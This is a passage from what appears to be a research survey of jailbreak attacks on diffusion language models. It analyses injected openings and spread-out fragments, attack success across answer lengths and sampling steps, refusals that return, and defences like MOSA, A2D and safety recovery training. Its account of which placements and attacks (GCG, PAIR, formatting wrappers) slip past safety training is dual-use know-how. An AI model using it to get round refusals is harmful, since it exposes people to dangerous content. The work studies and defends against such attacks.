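C(Y | X) = Σᵢ H(yᵢ | X) − H(Y | X),

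where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term adds up the uncertainty about each token separately, and the second is the uncertainty about the answer as a whole. The difference is zero if the tokens are independent, and it grows the more they depend on each other.

One of their examples is shuffling a list. Suppose a model has to write four items in random order. If it writes two at a time, the first two are different with probability 12/16, and the last two with probability 2/4, so it produces a valid list 37.5% of the time. If it writes all four at once, the list is valid 9.4% of the time. Writing one at a time always works, because each new item can depend on those already written.

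With several steps, the minimum error is the sum of the errors at each step. At eight tokens per step, a 1,024-token answer takes 128 steps and a 256-token answer takes 32, so the longer answer has four times as many chances for a bad combination. If each step had a 0.2% chance of starting a breakdown, 6% of the short answers and 23% of the long ones would break down. That gap of 16 points is close to the observed 13, even though the calculation assumes that the influence of the injected text stays the same. At one token per step, Kang and colleagues' minimum error is zero however much the tokens depend on each other, but the one-token comparison above only covers answers up to 256 tokens.

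Coarse sampling does not always ruin a long answer. *DepCap* (2026) describes a sampler that adjusts how many positions it fills each time it runs the model. With LLaDA-Instruct on GSM8K, it needed an average of 120.4 runs for a 1,024-position row, or 8.5 positions per run. Accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 79.8% at 512 positions and 78.8% at 256. On these problems, much of a long row is end-of-text padding, and a sampler can safely fill many of those tokens at once. An attacked answer that runs to the last position has no padding, so filling eight positions per step can damage it even if the same rate is harmless in a padded answer.

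### Spread-out text may compensate for coarse sampling

If the spread-out tests also used 128 steps throughout, as their listed settings suggest, their 1,024-token answers had eight tokens per step too. Yet the tuned models' success rates stayed stable. Coarse sampling alone can't explain the difference between the spread-out and fixed-place versions, but it could if spreading out the fragments makes coarse sampling less damaging. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Reducing the steps to 32 lowered success rates by up to 10 points in the spread-out version, compared with 21.5 and 14 points for the tuned models in the fixed-place version.

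Harmless tasks provide similar evidence. In *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Language Models through Template Infilling*, Lee, Kim and Kwak (2025) spread short headings, such as labels for the stages of a solution, through the answer and let the model fill the gaps. LLaDA-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 49.6% to 71.5% in 128-token answers, but was 49.2% when all the guidance came before the answer. Moving the headings had little effect on Dream's base version, whose accuracy was 44.6% with the standard arrangement and between 40.3% and 43.7% with the others.

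Lee and colleagues then lengthened the answers from 128 to 512 tokens with the number of steps fixed at 64. Accuracy fell with ordinary generation, but it fell much less with the headings. Like Zhang and colleagues' test, this one confounds length with coarser sampling, because the model went from generating two tokens per step to eight. But Lee and colleagues also reduced the number of steps at a constant length, and accuracy again fell less with the headings. Distance from the headings did not grow in that test, so the headings must also help with coarse sampling.

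When a heading is already in place further along the row, the model has to write text that leads up to it, so the choices it makes simultaneously can conflict in fewer ways. The headings may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also adds blank positions where the model is uncertain. In Dream's base version, this step alone raised accuracy from 36.0% to 44.6%.

The spread-out version may be stable because its fragments keep every part of the answer close to the injected text, as the distance form of dilution requires, or because they give the model an outline that keeps a coarsely sampled answer coherent. Both explanations could be true, and the published rates aren't enough to tell them apart.

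### What a cleaner test would hold fixed

The simplest remedy is to generate one token per step at every length, which means 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. This keeps the pace constant and removes the error from choosing tokens simultaneously, but the longest answers would need eight times as many steps as Zhang and colleagues' standard setting. A test could require less computation by holding a larger number of tokens per step constant, though errors would still accumulate in the longer answers, as the calculation above shows. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures parallelism by the average number of tokens per step and keeps it separate from the order in which the model fills the positions.

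Everything else should stay the same across lengths and arrangements, including the wording and number of the fragments, the requests, the block size, the guidance scale, the temperature and the judge. If distance matters, the gap in success between fixed-place and spread-out text should still widen with length at one token per step. If the gap disappears, the spread-out text was probably compensating for coarse sampling.

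A separate test could examine attention, which a model uses to weigh the tokens it can see. In *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied harmless instructions placed at fixed positions in the answer and found that diffusion models often gave them too little weight. Moderately raising the attention scores of the instruction tokens made the models follow the instructions better, but raising them too far damaged the writing.

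The same intervention could run in reverse. In a simplified model that ignores the request, suppose m injected tokens each have an attention score a points above every other answer token. Their share of the attention is

m·eᵃ / (m·eᵃ + L − m).

With a = 2, ten injected tokens receive 23% of the attention in a 256-token answer and 7% in a 1,024-token one. Lowering their attention scores by 1.4 in the short answer would also reduce their share to 7%. If the success rate then fell to near its 1,024-token level, loss of attention would be enough to explain the drop in long answers. If the success rate stayed high, something else about long answers would have to be the cause.

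Even a test at one token per step would need a control for writing quality. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, lengthened LLaDA's and Dream's answers to harmless tasks at that pace. Accuracy in maths and programming mostly levelled off or declined beyond 256 to 512 tokens. When they held the length at 1,024 and added steps, accuracy kept rising, so the number of steps mattered as well. Their samplers worked on the whole row at once, without blocks. LLaDA's padding collapse occurs in that setting, so the decline may be smaller with blocks of 32. Running harmless requests with harmless fragments in the same places would show how much of any remaining fall is unrelated to safety.

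## How a refusal can return after an injected opening

Refusals that return probably explain little of the fall seen when text is injected at fixed places, but they do occur in some answers, most clearly when the injected text is a single agreeing phrase at the start.

### Refusal at the start, end-of-text further along

A masked diffusion model predicts all the blank positions at once, so experimenters can see what it would write at the end of an answer before it has written the beginning. Zhang and colleagues examined these predictions for plain harmful requests. At the start of the answer, the model predicted refusal words with high confidence. In the middle and later positions it mostly predicted end-of-text tokens, since its refusals are short. At some positions in between, it showed no clear tendency and predicted words related to the request.

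Injecting an agreeing phrase suppressed the refusal at the start, but the model still predicted end-of-text tokens further along, which makes a long answer unlikely. In two of the three published examples, the model finished the agreeing sentence and then declined. In the third, it complied, but Zhang and colleagues consider the answer too short to be useful in practice. Stopping early can therefore limit the harm even when the refusal doesn't return.

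*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) reports the same behaviour in LLaDA on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. With an injected opening, the answers were short, and many began by agreeing but quickly reverted to a refusal.

Neither paper reports how many answers reverted to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues' success rates suggest that a minority did in LLaDA-Instruct. The agreeing phrase raised that model's success rate from 6% to 70%, so at most 30% of its answers can have failed because a refusal returned. In MMaDA-MixCoT, the phrase raised the rate only from 48% to 52%. It is unclear whether refusals explain the failures in that model, because all the published examples come from LLaDA-Instruct.

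A model's first predictions also give a rough measure of how inclined it is to refuse. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, calculated the ratio

R₀ = Σᵢ P_ref,i / Σᵢ P_comp,i

before the model had filled any position. P_ref,i is the probability of a typical refusal word at position i, and P_comp,i is the probability of a typical word of compliance. In LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, the ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% to 90% of the time.

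That figure fell to between 15% and 49% when the injected text was spread through the answer, so harmful requests usually had the lower ratio. Such text changes the model's balance between refusal and compliance before it writes anything. Bach and colleagues also studied an attack that replaces some of the model's tokens partway through denoising. The balance then recovered partially or not at all, depending on when the attacker intervened.

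### Refusals that appear but never reach the page

*Beyond Token Positions* gives a more detailed picture of why some refusals fail to return. *Beyond Token Positions* tracked refusal words at the first 16 positions of each answer while those positions were still blank:

| Model | Outcome | Refusal word was the top prediction at some point | Model wrote a refusal word | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
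| LLaDA | Unsafe answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA | Safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream | Unsafe answer | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream | Safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps in which the probability of the refusal words stayed above a threshold. By this measure, almost all the unsafe answers came close to a refusal at some point. That probably overstates how many did, because one top-ranked refusal word at one position is enough to count, and the list of refusal words for Dream includes "really" and "information". The difference in persistence between safe and unsafe answers is more informative, since the same list applies to both.

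The experimenters also forced the model to write a refusal word at a chosen step whenever that word was its top prediction somewhere in the answer. In the base models, doing this in the first few steps lowered the rate of harmful answers, but doing it after about the eighth step made little difference.

The researchers turned the finding into a decoding rule that writes a refusal word once it has stayed strong for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, the rule reduced LLaDA's harmful rate from 28.75% to 23.25% and Dream's from 10% to 5.25%, with almost no change in accuracy on school maths. LLaDA's small improvement suggests that in most of its unsafe answers the refusal was never strong enough to trigger the rule.

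The evidence conflicts on whether the opening is the most effective place for injected text. Xie and colleagues found that their attack worked better the later they placed the injected phrase. In *Beyond Token Positions*, an agreeing phrase at the start raised LLaDA's harmful rate from 1.3% to 93.9%, but the same phrase at the latest position tested raised it only to 29.7%. Dream's rate rose from 1.9% to 74.1% with the phrase at the start and to 5.1% with it at the latest position.

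The wording of the injected phrases may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues injected agreeing phrases at the start of the output and phrases from the middle of a set of instructions later on, so wording and position changed together. A phrase that presupposes earlier instructions may push the model harder towards compliance wherever it appears. *Beyond Token Positions* kept the wording constant, so it is the better test of position. The studies also used different judges, which may have differed in how they treated an answer that agrees and then declines.

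### The stepwise-reduction account

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, propose a more general reason for refusals to return, which is that each denoising step makes the answer a little safer. Let S be the set of safe texts, and let x_t be the answer when t steps remain, which is still uncertain because the model samples it. Its distance to safe text is

D(x_t, S) = 1 − P(x_t ∈ S),

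or the probability that the answer is not safe. He and colleagues assume that every step reduces this distance by at least some factor α_t, which is between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step:

D(x_{t−1}, S) ≤ α_t · D(x_t, S).

If an attack leaves the distance at no more than δ with t* steps remaining, applying the assumption at each of those steps gives

D(x₀, S) ≤ δ · α₁ · α₂ · … · α_{t*}.

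As a hypothetical example, suppose an injected opening leaves an 80% chance of an unsafe answer and every α is 0.9. With 10 steps remaining, the final chance of an unsafe answer is at most 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 28%. With 20 steps remaining, it is at most 9.7%. If every α is 0.99 instead, the upper bound after 20 steps is still 65%.

The algebra is correct, but more steps make the answer reliably safe only if the factors stay well below 1. It isn't enough for every factor to be below 1. For example, the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on never falls below one-half, no matter how many steps there are.

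He et al. support the assumption with measurements on LLaDA-1.5, using 128-token answers and 32 denoising steps. They attacked the model with GCG, an algorithm that searches for text to add to the request. At each denoising step, they sampled several answers and counted an answer as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. The estimated distance fell as denoising went on. GCG succeeded on 16% of the requests, compared with a published figure of about 50% for Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model.

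The list of refusal phrases is an unreliable measure of safety. He et al. also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. On JailbreakBench, 66% of LLaDA's answers to PAIR contained none of the listed phrases, but a judge rated only 18% as harmful. The list also includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer can count as safe. An answer sampled early in denoising may lack a refusal phrase because its text is not yet coherent. In that case, the measured distance would fall even if the model was always going to refuse.

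Some attacks seem to avoid the reduction. When He and colleagues wrapped the request in a harmless-looking formatting task, the product of the α values stayed close to 1, and the attack succeeded on 86% of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA and 87% with LLaDA-1.5. The distance also stayed high in LLaDA-1.5 under ReNeLLM, which combines wrapping with rewording. But in their appendix, the distance fell clearly under ReNeLLM in LLaDA and Dream. ReNeLLM succeeded about as often on LLaDA (63%) as on LLaDA-1.5 (64%), so a falling distance does not reliably mean an attack is failing.

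The distance was tracked only for attacks that work through the request, so applying the account to an injected opening is an extrapolation. In LLaDA's usual procedure, a token stays once it is final, so later steps cannot remove an agreeing phrase. They can "correct" an unsafe start only by changing what the model writes in the remaining blanks, as in the answers that agree and then decline.

An experiment on individual tokens supports this narrower reading. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, scored LLaDA's tokens by how closely their internal representations matched a pattern associated with harmful content. They then followed the tokens that had a risky score when they became final. After 32 more steps, most of these tokens still had a risky score even when the attack failed (64%, compared with 80% in successful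 attacks).

Their defence lets the model rewrite such tokens. If the first block looks unsafe, the defence masks it again, along with part of the request, and steers the model towards refusal as it rewrites the block. On JailbreakBench, this reduced the success rate of a fixed-prefix attack from 32.7% to 0.7%. The steering probably accounts for some of the drop, so the result does not measure the effect of remasking alone.

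### More steps are not the same as a longer answer

Stepwise reduction describes how an attack might fade over denoising steps, not with answer length. A 128-token answer and a 1,024-token answer that both take 32 steps have the same number of α factors. If the tester keeps the number of tokens per step constant, the longer answer takes more steps, and stepwise reduction predicts a safer result as long as the factors stay the same. There is no reason to expect the factors to stay the same, because generation length is part of the model's input.

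He and colleagues varied the length from 128 to 512 tokens, apparently at four tokens per step, and their formatting attack remained highly successful. This result doesn't show whether the account is correct, because the account predicts little fading with more steps when the product is already close to 1.

Other evidence suggests that longer answers are less safe. In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA-1.5 the same sensitive request at several generation lengths. It refused at the shorter lengths, but at the longer ones it acknowledged that the topic was sensitive and then gave potentially harmful content. A single request is weak evidence by itself, but Mo and colleagues also found that the harmful rate rose with length without injected text.

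Wen and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the model can take the allowed length into account because it attends to later positions as well as earlier ones. A short row resembles the short refusals in the training data, while a long row leaves space for detailed instructions. But the model also learned to pad short answers with end-of-text tokens, so it may still refuse when the row is long.

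R₀ could help test the hypothesis, but the calculation needs care. Bach and colleagues use a related score that sums the logarithm of the refusal-to-compliance ratio over all masked positions. They warn that this sum grows with the length of the row, so they divide it by the number of masked positions when they compare lengths. For example, if the logarithm is 0.5 at every position, the sum is 64 for 128 positions and 512 for 1,024, although the model is no more likely to refuse. Even an average could mislead if refusal words are likely only near the start, because a longer row adds positions where they are rare. Comparing the same opening positions at each length would avoid this problem.

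Wen and colleagues also studied length with an attack that alternates fixed text with gaps for the model to fill. They gave every gap the same number of masked tokens and varied that number, testing four models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The attack had limited success with 10 tokens per gap. With 50, success and harmfulness often declined again, which they attribute to irrelevant or meaningless text.

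This rise and fall resembles the results for injected text at fixed places, but distance from the injected text is a less likely cause here. In a 50-token gap with fixed text on both sides, no blank is more than 25 positions from that text. Larger gaps do make the fixed text a smaller share of the answer, so dilution could still be a cause.

### Training refusals further into the answer

If safety training acts mainly on the opening, an injected opening can bypass much of it, and training the model to refuse later in the answer should help. Xie and colleagues tested this with their method, MOSA. They used reinforcement learning to make LLaDA favour a refusal over a harmful continuation between the 20th and 60th tokens. Each refusal finished with a token that ends the answer, so that an answer with a compromised opening would still be short. For comparison, they trained another copy of the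 model in the same way on the initial tokens.

They then ran eight attacks on each version. The success rates below are averages over those attacks, using Xie and colleagues' own judge:

| Additional training | AdvBench | HarmBench | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | 69.8% |
| Initial tokens | 30% | 30% | 67.4% |
| Tokens 20 to 60 | 7% | 8% | 68.3% |

The last two versions differed only in the position of the trained refusal, so the middle of the answer seems to be a better place for extra training. It is unclear whether the middle matters most in an untrained model, because the experiment behind that claim changed the wording as well as the position.

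The attackers could only send requests, so the results do not show how well MOSA would work against someone who can insert text into the middle of the answer. Xie and colleagues observed that when an attacked model began without refusing and then produced the trained refusal, the text that followed was odd and incoherent. Some of the reduction in attack success may therefore come from this incoherence. MOSA was weakest against attacks that hide the request in a story or metaphor, which succeeded up to 14.7% of the time.

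*A2D* hides random tokens anywhere in harmful answers and trains the model to predict end-of-text at every hidden position. Because the share of hidden tokens varies from almost none to all, the model learns to stop at any stage of denoising. It also learns to reconstruct safe answers normally, which keeps it from stopping on those too.

The effect on injected text was large. In LLaDA, the success rate of an injected opening fell from 69.6% to 1.9%, and that of Wen and colleagues' attack fell from 82.9% to 1.3%. The average success rate over five attacks fell from 60.2% to 6.8% in LLaDA, from 58.4% to 9.1% in LLaDA-1.5 and from 40.2% to 2.8% in Dream. Ordinary refusal training on the same source of data barely helped LLaDA against an injected opening, which still succeeded 65.8% of the time. Training on human preferences reduced that rate to 9.0% in LLaDA, but only from 67.7% to 57.3% in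 LLaDA-1.5.

*A2D* also repeated its comparison with the untuned base model. With A2D training, the difference stayed large as harmful answers filled up, rather than fading after the first steps as it had before. PAIR's success rate against the A2D-trained LLaDA-1.5 stayed low at every generation length tested, so the architecture does not make the original model's increase with length unavoidable, at least for PAIR.

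A model that predicts end-of-text too readily would also appear safe. When Dream wrote from right to left without A2D training, PAIR attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, because the model produced mostly end-of-text tokens. The A2D-trained models answered every request in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On 70 long harmless requests, compliance after A2D training fell from 55.7% to 47.1% in LLaDA but rose from 45.7% to 54.3% in LLaDA-1.5, and both changes are within sampling error.

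## Why long answers break down into repetition

Masked diffusion models also produce broken text when nobody attacks them. In the experiments below, they continued web pages, followed everyday instructions, summarised articles and described photographs. Their repetition in these tasks cannot come from a refusal or from harmful injected text, so it suggests how a long row affects the writing by itself.

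### How one repeated word becomes many

LLaDA's usual sampler first fills the positions with the highest-confidence predictions. This rule favours common words, because confidence measures how concentrated a prediction is, not how much the token contributes to the answer. Suppose the model gives a comma a 60% probability at one position and gives three names 30% each at another. The sampler writes the comma first, although the name matters more.

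A repeat can start when two neighbouring positions have the same top token. Suppose "Earth" belongs in the answer once and is equally likely to be at position 5 or 6. It then has a 50% probability at each position. If the sampler fills both in one step, it writes "Earth Earth", which the model would never produce one token at a time. Kang and colleagues' shuffled lists went wrong for the same reason.

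A run of repeated words can keep growing because each repeat raises the model's confidence in the next, as Zhang and colleagues suggested happens in failed attacks. Meanwhile, positions that need specific content stay blank, and the model later has to fill them in around the repeated words, which the sampler does not correct.

This feedback is still a proposed explanation, but there is better evidence that bad tokens damage the predictions around them. In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) masked 30% of the tokens in 100 encyclopedia passages. LLaDA predicted 65% of the masked tokens correctly when the rest of the passage was intact, but about 12% after the researchers replaced half of the visible tokens with random ones.

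Allowing revision may not help if the sampler uses confidence to decide what to revise, because it will tend to keep repeated words that the model is confident in. Yu and colleagues also tried a sampler that masks some filled tokens again, mostly those with low confidence. With 512 positions and 64 steps, the answers averaged only 50 words, and 35% of neighbouring word pairs were still identical.

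### Changing the order of filling

The clearest evidence against the most-confident-first rule comes from a side experiment. Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, studied why some diffusion models use too few rare words, and ran LLaDA for comparison. They gave it the first 16 tokens of web documents to continue, then measured how many four-word sequences repeated an earlier one:

100 × Σᵥ (nᵥ − 1) / N,

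where nᵥ is the number of times sequence v occurs and N is the total number of sequences. A text that consists of one word written 12 times contains nine sequences, all identical, and scores 8/9, or 89%. Among human web documents of up to 1,024 tokens, 95% scored about 10% or less.

In short trial runs of 128 tokens, LLaDA's repetition score was 4.3%, and the problem wasn't apparent. At 512 tokens, the median was between 70% and 85%. Longer texts have more chances to repeat a sequence, but in the human documents this effect was small compared with LLaDA's increase.

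The 512-token run used a single block and filled two tokens per step. Yang and Pan excluded it from their results and repeated the test with blocks of 64 and one token per step, on 100 texts per setting:

| Filling order | Temperature | Repeated four-word sequences | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 0 | 80.9% | 6.9% |
| Most confident first | 0.5 | 77.6% | 6.9% |
| Most confident first | 1 | 63.8% | 7.2% |
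| Random | 1 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Most of the text still repeated at one token per step, when the model never chooses two tokens simultaneously, so severe repetition doesn't require coarse sampling. In the attack experiments, generating one token per step would therefore remove one cause of degeneration but might leave another.

Comparing the two orders at temperature 1 shows the effect of order alone. At that temperature, the model draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so it sometimes draws an unusual word. The most-confident-first rule then discards most of these words because their probability is low, while random order keeps them. This explanation fits the share of rare words, which was close to the human figure of 11.5% only with random order.

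The random-order text avoided repetition, but its wide vocabulary may be a sign of incoherence. It contained 28,599 different words per 100,000, compared with 7,919 for the other order at the same temperature. Mo and colleagues blame poor writing for some of the low harmful rates they saw with random order.

Breakdown also has causes other than confidence. In the length test, the fixed-direction orders did far worse than the confidence order at 1,024 positions, even though they do not use confidence to select positions.

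### When the model cannot stop

Ordinary answers from LLaDA often end early, which hides the problem. Yu and colleagues removed that escape by giving end-of-text tokens a probability of zero. They used 200 everyday instructions and 256 positions, and measured repetition as the share of neighbouring word pairs that were identical:

| Steps | Tokens per step | Normal: words / repetition | No end-of-text: words / repetition | No end-of-text, blocks of 32: words / repetition |
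|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 27 / 24.8% | 113 / 77.7% | 116 / 89.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 32 / 21.6% | 123 / 59.3% | 143 / 84.5% |
| 32 | 8 | 45 / 16.8% | 156 / 35.3% | 163 / 71.8% |
| 64 | 4 | 62 / 9.5% | 194 / 5.3% | 182 / 20.0% |
| 128 | 2 | 49 / 0.3% | 198 / 0.9% | 179 / 1.5% |

At 256 positions, preventing the model from stopping causes it to repeat neighbouring words mainly when sampling uses few steps. With 32 steps or fewer, its answers were three to four times as long and far more repetitive. Generating the answer in blocks made this worse, presumably because the tokens the model chose simultaneously were closer together. With 128 steps, the answers were still long, but almost no neighbouring words were identical.

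This measure misses some failures. An answer that repeats one sentence until it ends, as in Mo and colleagues' published example, may contain no identical neighbours. Yang and Pan's four-word measure would detect this repetition, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

Perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency, can make repetitive text look fluent. It measures how well a separate language model predicts the text. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but repetition also lowers the score because it is easy to predict. At 16 steps, LLaDA scored 39.1 normally and 5.1 with blocks and no end-of-text tokens, although 84.5% of the neighbouring words in the second case were identical.

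In the summarising tests, repeated punctuation was more common when a short answer had to fill a long row. With 64 steps, blocks and no end-of-text tokens, 23.8% of one-sentence news summaries ended in strings of full stops or commas. The reference summaries averaged 21 words, and the model had 128 positions to fill. The figure was 7.1% for news summaries of about 55 words in 256 positions, and below 1% for scientific abstracts, which come much closer to filling 256 positions.

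These results support the earlier suggestion that an injected suffix causes breakdown partly by preventing the model from stopping. Yu and colleagues blocked end-of-text tokens and found that harmless answers also deteriorated. A suffix does not block these tokens, but it may make them very unlikely.

### Longer rows at the same pace

Yu and colleagues then gave LLaDA 512 and 1,024 positions on 100 prompts, still without end-of-text tokens. Repetition reached 68.6% at 512 positions and 82.7% at 1,024. With blocks, it reached 89.1% and 96.5%. But they kept the number of steps at 64, so the model filled 8 tokens per step at 512 positions and 16 at 1,024.

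The results for 256 positions make it possible to compare different lengths at the same pace:

| Tokens per step | Lengths compared | No end-of-text | No end-of-text, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 → 512 | 35.3% → 68.6% | 71.8% → 89.1% |
| 16 | 256 → 1,024 | 59.3% → 82.7% | 84.5% → 96.5% |

Repetition still rose with length in every comparison. Without blocks, it rose from 5.3% at 256 positions to 68.6% at 512 when the number of steps stayed at 64, which meant eight tokens per step instead of four. Moving from four to eight tokens per step at 256 positions raised repetition to 35.3%, so this change could account for about half of the increase. The other half came with the longer output. It may reflect length itself or the larger number of steps at which a bad combination of tokens can start a run of repetition. The two sets of prompts may also have differed.

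Yu and colleagues also tested whether choosing words early causes the repetition. They trained LLaDA for 1,000 further steps to accept mixtures of words as input, so that a sampler could adjust every position gradually and choose words only at the end. With this sampler and 64 passes through the model, 11.1% of neighbouring pairs were identical at 512 positions and 28.4% at 1,024. With ordinary sampling, the same trained model produced 43.4% and 64.9% identical pairs at those lengths, even though it could write end-of-text tokens.

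Delaying the choice of words greatly reduced repetition, which fits the idea that early tokens constrain the rest of the answer. The comparison somewhat favors the new sampler, because the extra training prepared the model for blurred inputs. Repetition still rose with length, so early choices cannot fully explain it.

### Repetition from reused calculations

Caching can cause similar damage. A diffusion model normally recalculates its internal representation of the whole sequence at every step. This is slow for long answers, so some implementations save earlier calculations in a cache and update only some of them. The saved results are approximate because each new token can change the representations of all the others.

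Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoTA++*, measured the effect on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They asked for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs and counted the responses that contained at least one pair of identical neighbouring tokens. LLaDA-V is a version of LLaDA that accepts images, and dLLM-Cache and SlowFast are two caching methods:

| Model | Generation length | No cache | dLLM-Cache | SlowFast |
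|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 64 | 0.4% | 70.8% | 31.2% |
| LLaDA-V | 128 | 0.2% | 96.8% | 17.4% |
| LLaDA-V | 512 | 2.4% | 99.6% | 17.6% |
| MMaDA | 64 | 0.6% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| MMaDA | 128 | 0.6% | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| MMaDA | 512 | 0.4% | 97.4% | 96.0% |

Without a cache, the highest rate of responses with a repeated token among the three models tested was 4.6%, for LaViDa at 128 tokens. A long row therefore does not always produce repetition. But a description can end well before position 512, and the count covers only the text before the first end-of-text token, so these results provide little evidence about descriptions that are actually 512 tokens long.

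A response counts as repetitive if it contains even one pair of identical adjacent tokens, so longer responses are more likely to count. If one pair in 1,000 were identical by chance, 12% of 128-token responses and 40% of 512-token responses would count. The share of adjacent pairs that are identical avoids this problem. In LLaDA-V with dLLM-Cache, that share rose from 1.6% at 64 tokens to 7.0% at 128 and 14.7% at 512, where one response repeated the same token 455 times in a row. In MMaDA, the share was 11.1%, 6.2% and 11.4% at the same lengths, with no steady increase.

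Zhao and colleagues traced most of the problem to outdated cached calculations. When they updated the calculations for the whole response at every step, 0.6% of LLaDA-V's 128-token responses contained a repeat, compared with 96.8% when they did a full update only every seventh step and partial updates in between. Repeated tokens also tended to appear where the cache did not yet reflect recent changes nearby. Around repeats, an average of 1.01 neighbouring tokens had become final since a position was last updated, compared with 0.40 elsewhere.

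This resembles the "Earth Earth" example. Whether the sampler fills two positions at once or uses an outdated cache, the model chooses a word without accounting for the one just chosen for the neighbouring position. This is an interpretation, but it would explain why both shortcuts produce runs of the same token. A safety tester who turns on caching to make 1,024-token answers practical could therefore introduce a breakdown that the model does not otherwise have.

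### How a broken answer can still be harmful

An answer that breaks down into repetition can still be harmful, because the harmful content may come before the repetition starts. In one of Yu and colleagues' harmless examples, a version of LLaDA that had undergone further standard training described the Industrial Revolution coherently at first, then filled the second half of its answer with the word "factories". If the first half had contained usable instructions for a crime, they would have remained usable despite the repetition.

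A simple calculation shows how quality can fall with length while the rate of harmful content stays the same. Suppose the model writes from left to right in blocks, each token has a 0.2% chance of starting a collapse, and the harmful content takes up the first 100 tokens. The chance that this content is intact is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%, whatever the length of the answer. The chance that the whole answer is intact is 60% at 256 tokens but only 13% at 1,024. A judge that checked only for the harmful content would report the same rate at both lengths, although most of the longer answers had collapsed.

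In Mo and colleagues' safety test, the rate of harmful answers did fall at 1,024 positions, so this model is too simple to explain those answers. A longer row may make the collapse start earlier, as in their published example, where even the opening is garbled. The judge may also have marked down answers with a harmful opening and a meaningless ending.

The repeated text can also be about the harmful subject. When Yu and colleagues asked LLaDA to describe plate tectonics in 16 steps, it wrote half a sentence and then repeated "Earth" nine times. A repeated topic word gives a reader no instructions, but a repeated sentence may be all that a request needed, particularly if the request was for an insult or a false claim.

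In Mo and colleagues' fairness and privacy tests, LLaDA's bias and many of its leaks persisted at 1,024 positions, although its writing got worse. This is the best evidence that output can stay harmful even when its quality drops. Both tests require only a short piece of text, so neither shows that a long set of harmful instructions would remain intact.

The evidence for MMaDA is indirect. Zhang and colleagues' fixed-place attack still succeeded on at least half of the requests at 1,024 tokens. Some of those answers may have collapsed after the harmful part, but the success rates do not measure how many did.

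Dream provides a counterexample, though the comparison held length fixed. At 256 positions, it leaked private information in 30.8% of cases with nothing injected and in 21.7% with the long suffix. Mo and colleagues suggest that the suffix was too detailed for Dream to use, and that the model wrote meaningless text instead of the private information. Recording where repetition begins in each answer, and whether the harmful content comes before that point, would show whether breakdown more often prevents harm in each model or comes too late to prevent it.

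## What an injected opening does in models that write left to right

An autoregressive model does not take its length limit as input, so raising the limit could weaken an injected opening only through the extra text the model writes. Several studies have varied the length of the opening and found that longer ones work better, but the evidence on how a fixed opening's effect changes as the model writes more is indirect.

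### Safety training on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the usual explanation of why these openings work, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, using 330 harmful requests and a harmful answer to each. At every position k, they measured how far the two models' predictions diverged:

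D_k = Σᵥ p_a(v) log(p_a(v) / p_b(v)),

where p_a(v) and p_b(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the base model give to token v, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer was under way, both models continued it in much the same way. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

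Base models also seem to need little more than the opening words of a refusal to complete it. When Qi and colleagues started the models' responses with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% in Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% in Gemma. Safety training therefore only has to make such a phrase likely, because the base model can already write the rest of the refusal.

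Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Later, when the model learns from ratings of its own answers, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from.

To test the consequences, Qi and colleagues injected the first few tokens of the harmful answers into Llama 2's safety-trained version. They then trained it further on 256 harmful requests with what they call safety recovery examples. In half of the training cases, the answer began with 1 to 100 harmful tokens and then broke off into a refusal. In the other half, it refused from the start. These are the attack success rates:

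| Harmful tokens injected | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Five tokens produced most of the effect, and increasing the number from 10 to 40 added less than 6 points. The recovery training slightly reduced performance on ordinary instructions, lowering the model's win rate against a reference model from 51.8% to 49.5%.

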